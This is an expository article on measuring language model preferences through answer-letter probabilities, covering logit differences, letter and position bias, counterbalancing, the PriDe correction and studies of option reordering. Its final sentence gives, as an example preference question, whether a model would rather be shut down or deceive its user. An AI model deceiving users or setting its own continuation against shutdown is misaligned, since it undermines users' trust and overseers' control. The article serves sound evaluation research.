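# Answer letters as a measure of what a language model prefers

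## What a lettered answer measures and what it is assumed to show

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) that could come next. Researchers can use these probabilities to get a choice from a model quickly, without having it write a full reply. They write a question, list the possible answers under letters, ask for only a letter, and record the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B". Researchers have treated these probabilities as measures of what a model knows, which opinions it holds, how it tends to behave and what it values.

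The numbers are exact, but their meaning is less clear, because a model can favour "A" for reasons unrelated to the text beside it. It may favour that letter whatever it stands for, or favour whichever option comes first. The preference most of these researchers want to measure is a tendency to choose one option's content over another's, and it should persist when the order, labels or wording change. How closely the letter reflects such a preference depends on the model, the question and, more than one might expect, how the experimenter summarises the numbers.

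### From a prompt to a logit difference

In a typical question from *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), the model is told to choose between two financial portfolios and answer with A or B only. Option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while Option B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The prompt ends with "I choose Option", so a letter is the natural next token.

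The model processes the prompt once, in what engineers call a forward pass, and produces a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how random the output is. At $\tau = 1$ the logits are not rescaled. As $\tau$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the token with the highest logit.

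Suppose the logit is 2.0 for "A" and 3.0 for "B". Their exponentials are 7.4 and 20.1, and suppose the exponentials of all the other tokens' logits add up to 9.2. Then "A" has a probability of 0.20, "B" has 0.55, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.25. Researchers usually drop that remainder and rescale the two letter probabilities to sum to one, which gives 0.27 and 0.73. The logit difference, B minus A, is 1.0, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of B's probability to A's. Rescaling doesn't change this difference because it divides both probabilities by the same number.

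With two letters, the logit difference determines the rescaled probability, and vice versa. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, point out that the probability always rises with the difference, so both measures rank a set of questions in the same order. They use the difference because they expect it to respond more linearly to changes in the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes.

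A model's vocabulary may contain "A" both with and without a leading space, and Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of such variants. Many commercial models do not expose their logits, so experimenters have to ask the same question repeatedly and count letters. Counting works if the replies are random draws, but it works badly if the model always outputs its most probable token, because a model that gives "A" a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 will both answer "A" every time. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how models pick among equally valid integers, also notes that a repeated top answer does not establish that the probability is concentrated on it.

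### Uses of the method and the assumption behind them

Lettered answers are most familiar from knowledge tests. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, read the probabilities of the option letters and took the most probable letter as the model's answer, as the mainstream evaluation programs do. Opinion and value surveys put questionnaire items to a model in a similar way, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural value orientation, discusses the order of the options as one of the contested choices in that work. Tan and colleagues draw on a collection of more than 100 behaviour tests, with questions written by a language model. They score a model by how far it favours the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour. To elicit preferences, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models which of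 two states of the world they would prefer, using pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, and fitted a numerical utility to each outcome. Researchers also use lettered answers in steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its output. They often measure the effect by the logit difference, and contrastive activation addition, a popular steering method, computes the vector from lettered answers.

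All of these uses assume that the letter reflects a choice between the contents of the options. The assumption is fairly harmless in a knowledge test, because there is an answer key and a model that ignored the contents would score near chance on a well-shuffled test. A question about values has no answer key, and a single answer does not show whether the model output "A" because of the content of option A or for some other reason.

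Treating a model's answer letter as its preference assumes more than one thing. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) observe in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* that a model answering a lettered question has to settle on an option and then output the symbol that stands for it, a step they call symbol binding. A model could settle on one option and output the letter for another. It could also bind perfectly and still add something to the score of "A" that has nothing to do with either option.

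Buchanan and Foster offer the most careful theoretical defence of reading the letter as a choice. They prove that the softmax is equivalent to a standard economic model in which a chooser assigns each option a utility, adds a random shock drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and picks the option with the largest total. The logits play the role of the utilities, so researchers can record them directly, whereas economists studying people have to infer utilities from choices. But the equivalence holds for any set of logits, including those of a model that answers "A" to every question, so it cannot by itself show that the logits express a preference. To show that, Buchanan and Foster must also assume that a letter's logit is a rescaled utility of the option behind it, plus a constant shared by all tokens in the prompt. They treat the consequences of this assumption as hypotheses to test.

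### The case for using letters

The strongest practical argument for lettered answers is that they take little compute and are easy to score. For a model with public weights, one forward pass per question yields the exact logits. Repeating it adds no information, because the same prompt gives the same logits, whatever the temperature. Scoring also needs no judge. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) note in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that they only have to read a single letter and map it back to the option it stood for, whereas someone who collects free text has to decide what each reply means, or ask another model to decide, which introduces that model's errors.

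Researchers can instead compare how probable the model finds the text of each option. But long options are less probable than short ones simply because they contain more tokens, so the researcher must correct for length, and Zheng and colleagues found that models usually answered knowledge questions less accurately this way. Letters avoid the length problem. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) show formally that if each option has its own one-token label, the probability of the label is the total probability of every continuation that starts with it. One token therefore represents the whole committed answer, however long the option's text is. This result applies to what the label encodes within the lettered question, and leaves open whether the same model would give that answer without letters.

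Letters also give graded scores. In the portfolio study, Buchanan and Foster fit each model with a utility equal to the expected return minus $\beta$ times the raw second moment of the returns (the variance plus the squared mean), where $\beta$ expresses aversion to risk. For the two portfolios above, option B has the higher utility whenever $\beta$ is below 7/419, or about 0.017. All twelve models have estimates below that figure, so all of them should pick B. But the published estimates imply a logit difference of roughly 8 for Google's Gemma 4, which makes B nearly certain, and only about 0.2 for Mistral's Ministral 3, which makes B only slightly more likely than A. Recording only the chosen letter would lose this difference, which matters because a modest letter bias could reverse Ministral's answer but would barely affect Gemma's.

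There is also direct evidence that the letters respond to content. After correcting for order, Buchanan and Foster found that every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts, in every such pair tested. A model that ignored the contents could not do this. But these comparisons are easy, and researchers tend to be interested in close ones.

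### Four standards for checking the letter

The most natural check on a lettered answer is the text answer, the option the model endorses in its full written reply. People who use a model read its replies and rarely see its token probabilities, so a letter that disagrees with the reply is a poor guide to what they will see. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two often disagreed. But a written reply is also only one sample from a distribution. It changes with the instructions and with how much room the model has to reason. The model may also decline to choose, and somebody has to classify the reply. When the letter and the text differ, the text does not necessarily reflect the model's preference.

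Stability is a second standard. The experimenter reverses the options, renames the labels, rewords the question or translates it, and checks whether the model still chooses the same content. Mazeika and colleagues did much of this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They compared the fitted utilities across seven languages, several phrasings and label pairs such as Red and Blue or Alpha and Beta, and reported high correlations throughout. Stability is close to part of the definition of a preference, so failing the test seriously weakens the claim that the answers show one. Passing is weaker evidence, because a model that always picks the longer option will pass any number of reorderings. Correlations can also be high over a wide range of outcomes even when answers on the close pairs are unstable. A ranking that puts "saving a child" far above "a pet parrot" will look stable even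 if the model's choices between outcomes in the middle keep changing.

Another kind of evidence is the model's conduct in tasks, such as managing an actual portfolio or contradicting an actual user. Researchers disagree about whether a lettered answer counts as a stated preference or as conduct. Mazeika and colleagues class their lettered answers as stated preferences, in contrast to preferences inferred from choices, while Buchanan and Foster treat the same kind of output as a revealed preference, because the letter is the choice. Buchanan and Foster also warn that their estimates describe a class of risky allocations and need not summarize behaviour outside it, and they note that people's attitudes to risk also vary between domains. Conduct matters more in practice than answers to any questionnaire, but it reflects ability, instructions and whatever the task rewards as well as preference.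 For example, a model that says it prefers caution and then buys volatile shares may have misjudged the risk.

The last standard is the model's internal states. Wong and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input, on two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The probes could recover the winning option's position in the list from activations just after the final option, but could recover its letter only later, near the point of answering. A position probe therefore seems to show which content the model selected before any letter is involved, but it still depends on its training labels. In that study, the labels came from the questions' correct answers. For a question about values, the researcher would have to train the probe on the model's own choices, as read from letters or text, and the probe would carry over any errors in those readings.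 A probe may also detect information that the model does not use in answering.

So each standard can show that a letter is misleading in some respect, but none can serve as the true preference for grading the others. Won and colleagues go further and argue that there is no single true value to recover, since what a model chooses depends on the conditions of measurement. They still consider readings invalid if they follow the letter regardless of which option it stands for. This seems right, since we can reject a measurement for ignoring the options without knowing what a perfect measurement would have shown.

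### An additive model of letter and position bias

A small piece of algebra covers most of what can go wrong when a model responds partly to content and partly to the label or place. Call the two options $x$ and $y$. Let $d$ be the content preference for $x$ over $y$, in logits, and let $b$ be the advantage that an option gains over its rival by being option A. The log-odds of choosing $x$ (the logit of its letter minus the logit of the other) are then

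$$d + b \ \text{ when } x \text{ is A}, \qquad d - b \ \text{ when } x \text{ is B}.$$

Several groups have reached this model in different ways. Buchanan and Foster include a constant for the first option, labelled A, in their regression. Yu and colleagues write each label's logit as the logarithm of the answer's probability plus a term for its position. Zheng and colleagues multiply a prior probability for the letter by the probability the language model assigns to the content, which becomes a sum after taking logarithms.

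Take a mild preference for $x$, $d = 0.4$, and a larger bias towards A, $b = 1.0$.

| Presentation or summary | Log-odds of $x$ | Probability of $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ is A | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| $x$ is B | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| Average of the two probabilities | – | 0.58 |
| Average of the two logit differences | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Share of orders in which $x$ has the top letter | – | 0.50 |

A researcher who asks the question once will report a strong preference for $x$ if $x is printed as A, and a preference for $y$ if $x$ is printed second, even though the model and its content preference are the same in both cases. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal multiple-choice tests, describes the corresponding problem for knowledge: a model that favours one slot scores above chance whenever the correct answer is in that slot, and testing with a single order does not show whether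 the model recognised the answer or just favoured the slot.

The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means asking the question with the options in every order, or in a balanced set of orders, and averaging the results. The principle comes from surveys of people. According to *GYROval*, the direction of order effects in people depends on whether they see or hear the options. The paper notes that this finding does not carry over directly to a model reading text, but that the practice of rotating the order does. With two options, a swap is enough. Four options have 24 orders, so Zheng and colleagues use a cyclic set of four, in which each option appears under each letter exactly once. *GYROval* regards such permutation as the only workable remedy when a hosted model returns text without probabilities.

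### What averaging repairs and what it hides

Under the additive model, averaging the log-odds of $x$ over the two orders removes $b$ and leaves $d$. Buchanan and Foster do this by taking half the difference between the A-minus-B logit gaps in the original and the swapped question. Half the sum of the same two gaps gives $b$, so estimating the bias requires no further measurements, and the experimenter has no good reason to leave it out of the report.

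Yu and colleagues prove that, for two options, averaging the probabilities instead always puts the preferred option above one half but generally misstates the strength of the preference. In the example the error is small, with an average of 0.58 rather than 0.60. With the same $d$ and a bias of 5.0, however, the two probabilities are 0.995 and 0.010, and their average of 0.503 shows almost no preference.

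Counting only the top letter is cruder still. The count is exactly 50% whenever $b$ is larger than $d$ (ignoring signs), because the model picks the same letter in both orders, and it is 0% or 100% whenever $d$ is larger. The count therefore cannot show a mild preference. Experiments with commercial models often use something between the averaged probability and this count. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, mostly put each prompt to the model ten times at a temperature of 1 and pool the counts from both orders. If the additive model holds, such counts estimate the averaged probability, 0.58 here, whereas a run at temperature zero would have produced 50%. A reader comparing studies could mistake this for a difference between models.

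A figure near 50% is therefore hard to interpret. Won and colleagues compare it to the result of an exam candidate who ticks the top box on every paper without reading the answers. If half the papers print the two answers in reverse order, each answer gets exactly 50% of the ticks, and the candidate seems to have weighed both and found them equal. A model with $d = 0$ gives this figure whether $b = 0$ or $b = 3$. The model in the worked example, which does have a preference, also gives it if the experimenter counts only the most probable letter in each order. Won and colleagues call giving the same letter in both orders position lock, and want every average reported with the share of questions on which it occurs.

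Mazeika and colleagues interpret the same behaviour more charitably, as indifference that the answer format does not let the model express. On their account, averaging the two orders correctly turns a constant "A" into an even split. The algebra allows that reading but does not require it, because always picking the same letter shows only that the content preference, $d$, is smaller than the bias. The model is close to indifferent if the bias is small, but if the bias is large, $d$ could be quite large too without changing which letter the model picks.

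Position bias can create an apparent difference where the contents produce none, if it is stronger for one set of questions than for another. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines experiments in which models chose between texts, some of which they had written themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B seemed to like its own product descriptions less than those of other models, by 0.195 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it had decided 72% of the items for its own descriptions by position, against 26% for the others, which pulled the score for its own descriptions further towards one half. Among the items that it decided the same way in both orders, the difference was 0.019 in the opposite direction. These scores were all averaged over both orders, so averaging gives little protection when the strength of the bias varies.

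The additive model is an approximation. The advantage of being listed first might be larger for a long option than for a short one, or appear only when the option is alarming. Yu and colleagues allow for this by adding a leftover term to each logit. If the average leftover for any option is at most $\varepsilon$, the recovered difference between two options can be wrong by up to $2\varepsilon$. For the example's preference of 0.4, the recovered ordering is guaranteed to be correct only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.2. Yu and colleagues do not estimate how large these leftovers are in trained models, so an experimenter cannot tell from the bound alone how large the error is in practice.

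### Why a swap cannot separate letter from position

In an ordinary list, A always comes first. Moving an option from A to B changes both its letter and its position, so $b$ is the sum of a letter bias $l$ and a position bias $p$, and no number of swaps can separate them. The value of 1.0 in the example could come from $l = 0.8$ and $p = 0.2$, or equally from $l = -0.5$ and $p = 1.5$, which would mean the model slightly avoids the letter A and strongly favours whichever option it reads first.

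To separate the two explanations, the experimenter has to break the link between letter and place. If B is listed before A, the option in first place gains $p - l$ over its rival. This is −0.6 in the first case and 2.0 in the second, so the two explanations now predict different results. Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters in this way, and in another test removed them and had the models choose by the text of the options. A shuffled list such as B, D, A, C is odd to read, though, and that by itself may lower accuracy.

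A cleaner test uses options with identical text. The content preference is then zero, so any departure from an even split is bias. Buchanan and Foster ran 170 such pairs, but always put A first, so their result combines the effects of letter and position. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of a decision model that does not generate text token by token, assigned letters to positions at random, so it could estimate the two effects separately. It also found that a position bias can persist among identical options after training has removed most order-dependent answers to realistic questions. The size of $b$ in one setting is therefore an unreliable guide to its size in another.

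The distinction between $l$ and $p$ hardly matters to someone who only wants $d$, because, as Zheng and colleagues note, removing their sum removes both. It matters to anyone who wants to explain the bias or expects new labels to remove it, because renaming A and B can change $l$ but does not directly affect $p$.

### What rescaling discards

The rescaled probability and the logit difference compare the offered letters with each other, and do not depend on how likely the model was to give any of them. Suppose one model puts 0.75 on "A" and 0.25 on "B", while another puts 0.06 on "A", 0.02 on "B" and the remaining 0.92 on tokens that begin a refusal, a request for more information or an objection that neither option is acceptable. Both models have a rescaled probability of 0.75 for A and a logit difference of 1.1. If it could answer freely, the second model would start its answer with one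 of the letters only 8% of the time.

Buchanan and Foster measure the total probability a model puts on the offered letters, which they call completeness. It was above 0.99 for five of their seven open-weight models but 0.758 for Llama 3.1 70B, which put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens. Some of those tokens may only be formatting, such as an asterisk before a bold letter, and others may start a different answer, but completeness does not distinguish the two. *When Every Choice Is Correct* also separates the probability of giving a valid answer from the preference among valid answers, and cautions that these preferences are not how often a model would give each answer in unrestricted replies. The missing probability is most a problem on questions about values, because declining to choose is often reasonable there and may be the usual response for some models.

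## Experiments that reorder and relabel the options

Questions with a known answer give the cleanest test of whether answer letters are reliable. If a model changes its answer to a question about electronics after researchers shuffle the options, it has made at least one error, because only one option is right. Researchers can count such errors without a theory of what the model prefers. A changed choice between two values is harder to interpret, because the model may have been close to indifferent.

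The simplest design puts the correct option at A for every question, then at B for every question, and so on, and compares the accuracies. Some experimenters instead rotate the option texts under fixed letters, using the cyclic orders described earlier, to compare a model's answers to the same question across those orders. Both designs measure selection bias as a whole. To isolate the effect of the letters, experimenters print them out of order, replace them with other symbols or leave them out.

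### Accuracy swings in the 2023 experiments

Zheng and colleagues ran all of these experiments on 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and 19 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used three benchmarks: MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects; ARC-Challenge, a school science test; and CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question instead of four. The table shows the percentage of MMLU questions that each of four models answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt.

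| Model | Original order | All correct at A | At B | At C | At D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA 30B loses 27 points when the correct answers move from A to D, while Falcon gains 31. The placement can also reverse a ranking. LLaMA trails GPT-3.5 by 14 points in the original order but beats it when every correct answer is at A.

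Zheng and colleagues measure the bias by first computing a model's recall for each letter, which is the share of questions it gets right among those whose correct answer is at that letter. They then take the standard deviation of the recalls, which is zero if the model is equally accurate at every letter. On MMLU with the options in their original order, the standard deviation was 8.5 points for LLaMA 30B and 5.5 for GPT-3.5.

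The favoured letter was hard to predict. Models of different sizes from one family, trained on the same data, did not favour the same letter, although a given model tended to favour the same one across subjects. Adding worked examples to the prompt could also change which letter a model favoured. LLaMA 30B avoided C with no examples and favoured it with five.

### Separating the letter from the place

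Zheng and colleagues printed the option letters in random order, so that any letter could appear in any position. If GPT-3.5 favoured certain positions, this should have evened out its recalls, but their standard deviation hardly changed, going from 5.5 to 5.1 on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.7 on ARC. When the researchers removed the letters and asked for the text of the chosen option, the standard deviation fell to 1.0 on MMLU and 0.6 on ARC. They concluded that letter bias was the main cause of the uneven recalls, and that position bias existed but varied irregularly between models and tasks.

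Changing the labels did little to reduce the bias. On MMLU the standard deviation was 3.8 with numbers, 6.8 with lower-case letters and 8.1 with capital letters in brackets. Telling the model that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly gave 6.1, slightly worse than leaving that instruction out.

The conclusion about letters fits GPT-3.5 better than some of the other models. Removing the letters cut the standard deviation on MMLU from 17.4 to 2.6 for LLaMA 13B, but only from 8.5 to 7.0 for LLaMA 30B, and raised it from 7.5 to 9.6 for Llama 2 13B. Zheng and colleagues suggest that letter and position bias may partly cancel in cases like Llama 2 13B. Removing the letters also changed the form of the answer. GPT-3.5 had to write out a whole option, and the experimenters scored the open models by the probability each model gave to an option's text. Either the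 missing letters or the new form of answer could have reduced the bias.

### How PriDe estimates and removes the bias

Asking each question in every cyclic order removes much of the bias, whatever its cause, but it multiplies the cost by the number of options. Zheng and colleagues designed a cheaper correction called PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation. It starts from the additive model of the previous section, written as a product of probabilities:

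$$P_{\text{observed}}(d_i \mid I) = \frac{1}{Z_I}\,P_{\text{prior}}(d_i)\,P_{\text{debiased}}(o_{I(i)})$$

Here $d_i$ is a letter, $I$ is an order of the options, and $o_{I(i)}$ is the text labeled $d_i$ in that order. $Z_I$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The prior is the combined advantage of a letter and its position, and the debiased probability is meant to depend only on the text.

The next step is to take logarithms and average them over the cyclic orders. Each letter has then stood beside each text exactly once, so the texts contribute the same total to every letter and only the prior differs between letters:

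$$P_{\text{prior}}(d_i) = \frac{e^{m_i}}{\sum_j e^{m_j}}, \qquad m_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{I} \log P_{\text{observed}}(d_i \mid I)$$

where $m_i$ is the average logarithm for the letter $d_i$ and $n$ is the number of cyclic orders.

In the earlier two-option example, the content preference is 0.4 and the bias towards A is 1.0. In the first order, the model gives A a probability of 0.80 and B 0.20. After the swap, it gives A 0.65 and B 0.35. Averaging the logarithms amounts to taking geometric means, which are 0.72 for A and 0.26 for B. Rescaling these to sum to one gives a prior of 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B.

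Suppose the model is asked a new question only once and assigns probabilities of 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B. Dividing these by the prior gives 0.82 and 1.48, which rescale to 0.36 and 0.64. The corrected answer is B, although the model originally gave A the higher probability.

The experimenter asks a small share of the questions in all the cyclic orders, averages the priors from those questions, and divides the probabilities for all the remaining questions by that average. This needs no answer key. With four options and a 5% share, it takes 1.15 times as many queries as asking every question once, compared with four times as many for asking every question in all the cyclic orders.

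On ARC, PriDe with a 5% sample lowered the standard deviation of recalls by 5.6 points and raised accuracy by 1.3 points, on average over the 20 models. The full cyclic set lowered the standard deviation by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7. PriDe achieved about two thirds of the full set's reduction in bias but less than a quarter of its gain in accuracy. Part of the full set's accuracy gain probably has little to do with letters, since averaging over four orderings of the options also reduces other errors.

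PriDe assumes that the model's belief in each text stays the same in every order, that a letter's advantage does not depend on the text beside it, and that the average prior from the sample applies to the other questions. With Llama 2 70B, PriDe raised the standard deviation on MMLU from 4.1 to 5.7, whereas the full cyclic set lowered it to 2.5. Since reordering reduced this model's bias, the problem was probably that PriDe applied one average prior to questions on which the bias differed. Accuracy could also fall slightly when the prior came from a distant subject, and Zheng and colleagues advise estimating it again when the questions change.

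### Worked examples and the form of the reply

The removal test did not show whether the labels or the form of the reply mattered more. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, varied the two separately on 13 open models. Their diagnostic test, NonsenseQA, has 1,000 questions with four options each. The questions and options are made of random words, and the "correct" answer is drawn at random, so the expected score from guessing is 25%.

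Each question followed five worked examples of the same kind, and when the correct answer was moved to a new position, it was moved in the examples too. A model might therefore see five examples answered C and then a question whose answer was also C. With ordinary letters, some models scored above 95% on these nonsense questions, and none averaged below 40%. With the answers in their original mixed order, all of the models scored about 25%.

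Nowak and colleagues call this a bias, but it differs from LLaMA 30B favouring A with no examples in the prompt. A model that answers C after five examples with the answer C is using the only information the prompt contains. OpenAI's GPT-OSS followed the pattern and referred to the earlier answers in its reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B consistently scored above 50% without mentioning them, and Google's Gemma 3 27B followed the pattern less reliably. All three models pose the same risk for anyone who measures preferences with worked examples in the prompt, because the letters in the examples can carry over into the answer.

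Replacing the letters with identical dashes, while still asking for a letter, reduced the copying somewhat. Keeping the letters but asking for the full text of the option reduced it more, and brought six of the 13 models close to chance on average. Making both changes brought eight models close to chance. The form of the reply had a larger effect than the labels, which suggests that some of the improvement Zheng and colleagues saw when they removed the letters came from changing how the models answered. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, though, because Zheng and colleagues' main test of removing the letters had no examples to copy.

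Nowak and colleagues recommend making both changes in ordinary benchmarks. Every option is marked with the same dash. The model being tested may reason before it repeats its chosen option in full, and a small language model then matches that text to the most similar option. In their timing test, this took about 3% longer than asking for a letter. They measured the benefit by dividing the variance of a model's accuracy across option orders under the new protocol by its variance under the old one. The geometric mean of this ratio over all models and five real benchmarks was 0.33.

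That average slightly overstates the protocol's benefit, because on four of the benchmarks the experimenters had again moved the answers in the examples along with the correct answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they left the examples alone, and the ratio was 0.49, but the variance of four models rose, and that of Qwen3 14B tripled. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the mean ratio was 0.99. Position bias can survive because the dashes still form a list with a first and a last item. The protocol also provides no letter probabilities, so it loses the graded score that made letters attractive for measuring preferences.

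### Errors that follow the letter across models

A letter bias can also be mistaken for missing knowledge. If the same models tend to fail the same group of questions, a natural explanation is that they lack some fact or skill those questions need. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested this explanation by having 24 models from ten families answer 500 MMLU questions in four rotations of the options.

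Ali marked each answer right or wrong, computed the correlation between each pair of questions across the models, and extracted the main patterns (eigenvectors) from these correlations. Each question has a loading on each pattern, which measures how strongly the question belongs to that pattern. The first pattern was general skill. The second was larger than expected from models with a single skill and some guessing, so a reader could have taken it for a second kind of knowledge.

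When the options were rotated, a question's loading followed the letter of its correct answer more closely than its content. Suppose the correct answer moves from B to C. If the loading comes from the question's content, it should resemble the question's old loading. If it comes from the letter, it should resemble the average loading of the questions whose answer was originally at C. Over the three rotations, the new loadings correlated with the letter's old loadings at 0.60 to 0.64, and with the questions' own old loadings at −0.06 to 0.16.

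Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, was largely responsible for the second pattern. It answered A in 81% of its replies in the original order, so it seemed to know the answers to questions whose correct option was A. Removing it reduced the pattern's size (its eigenvalue) from 49.9 to 35.0, which one skill plus guessing could explain, whereas removing any other single model left it above 47. A weaker letter pattern remained among the other 23 models. The study therefore shows that one strongly biased model can create what looks like a gap in knowledge across a whole group, but not that all 24 models share a letter bias.

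Ali's remedy is to count a question as correct only if the model gets it right in all four rotations. If a model guesses with fixed letter probabilities, its chance of success is the product of those four probabilities, which is at most $(1/4)^4$, or 1 in 256, however uneven they are. The rule limits the effect of letter bias on pure guesses, but some of the effect may remain if the bias also influences answers the model partly knows.

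Sampling can produce a similar pattern within one model. When Ali gave all the questions in a run the same random seed, the same random numbers helped pick the letter every time. In a run with Qwen2.5 7B, the letter of the correct answer explained 73% of the variation in the questions' loadings on the largest pattern. Giving each question an independent seed removed the detectable structure, so experimenters who estimate preferences by counting sampled letters should do the same.

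### Size and reasoning

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the moving test on MMLU with eight much larger models. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst positions for the correct answer, both when it had to give a letter at once and when the prompt told it to think step by step.

| Model | Letter at once | Letter at once, five examples | Step by step |
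|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The first column gives little support to Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models have less bias. The smallest model is the most biased, but Qwen3 235B has almost twice the gap of Qwen3 8B, and DeepSeek V4 has a wider gap than the smaller V3.2. Reasoning makes a clearer difference, since no gap in the last column exceeds 5.1 points. Reading a letter's probability straight after the question gives the model no room to reason, as in the first two columns.

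The older results are mixed as well. On MMLU, the standard deviation of recalls for the base versions of Llama 2 fell from 23.0 at 7 billion parameters to 7.5 at 13 billion and 4.1 at 70 billion. The chat versions stayed between 12.8 and 14.3 at all three sizes. In 2023, reasoning lowered GPT-3.5's standard deviation only from 5.5 to 4.5 on MMLU and did not change it on ARC. Newer models probably benefit more from reasoning because their developers have trained them to do it.

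A small gap in English did not guarantee a small gap in other languages. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3 32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek V4's gap was at most 3.4 points in all five languages tested. The non-English runs used 1,425 questions each, so chance could explain a difference of a point or two there, but not the large gaps.

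Li and colleagues also say that the bias nearly disappears in models with a thinking mode, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Their evidence from multiple-choice questions comes from two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias even without the thinking mode. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) adds evidence from eight reasoning models on the American law school admission test. Ku shuffled the five options of 1,037 questions once, using the same shuffle for every model. GPT-5's accuracy went from 98.8% to 98.7%, none of the six larger models' accuracies changed by more than 0.3 points, and no model chose some letters significantly more often than others.

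This is good evidence that order matters little when a model can work out the answer. It is weaker evidence that the bias has gone, because a model that gets 98% of the questions right has few left where a bias could change its answer. Reasoning also doesn't always counteract irrelevant cues. In GPT-OSS's case, the reasoning led it to the letters in the worked examples.

### Reward models as a possible source

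None of these experiments explains where the bias comes from. One possible source is the reward model, which developers train on human judgements to score replies and then use to train a language model. If the reward model gave higher scores to a certain letter or position, the language model could learn to favour it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models in *One Bias After Another* and report position bias in both free-form text and multiple-choice questions.

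They also report that a simple correction reduces position bias. They average a reward model's activations over each of two contrasting sets of examples, take the difference between the averages as a direction, and subtract each new activation's component along that direction. The same method reduced biases about length and expressions of uncertainty, but it worked poorly for sycophancy. A single direction therefore seems to capture much of the position bias inside a reward model, though this doesn't show how the bias arose.

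The finding shows that reward models have a bias of this kind, which they could pass on to the language models trained with them. It does not show that they do pass it on, and there are reasons to doubt that they are the main source. Reward models are themselves adapted from language models, including Llama and Qwen in four of the five cases that Fein and colleagues studied, so they may have inherited the bias. LLaMA 30B, a base model that had not been trained with a reward model, already had a strong one.

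The Llama 2 models allow a rough check of whether reward models affect the bias, because Meta used reward models to train the chat versions. On MMLU, the chat versions were more biased than the base versions at 13 and 70 billion parameters and less biased at 7 billion. On CommonsenseQA, they were less biased at all three sizes. Chat training includes other steps, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward model, but a strong effect in one direction should have been visible. Zheng and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes, including the composition and order of the training data and the capacity of the model.

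### Stable accuracy with unstable answers

Accuracy can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. In Ku's experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its reasoning) scored 56.7% before the shuffle and 57.5% after it. But it got 150 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and 158 right that it had missed, so its result changed on 30% of the test. A similar 8-billion-parameter model's result changed on 25% of the test, while its accuracy moved by only 0.1 percentage points. These counts understate how many answers changed, because they omit moves from one wrong option to another.

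Ku attributes the changes to randomness because the gains and losses balance. But a letter bias would also produce balanced gains and losses if the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters before and after the shuffle. The even spread of chosen letters is evidence against a general preference for one letter. So is Ku's finding that the 7-billion-parameter model, when asked each question five times with the options in the same order, gave the same answer every time on only 35% of the questions. Much of the instability is therefore probably random. Measuring how much would require comparing the changes between two orders with the changes between repeated runs in the same order.

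These errors may not matter much for a benchmark score, because they cancel out across questions. They matter more in a study of preferences, where the finding is often the answer to a single question, such as whether a model would rather be shut down or deceive its user. An opposite error on another question does not correct that answer.

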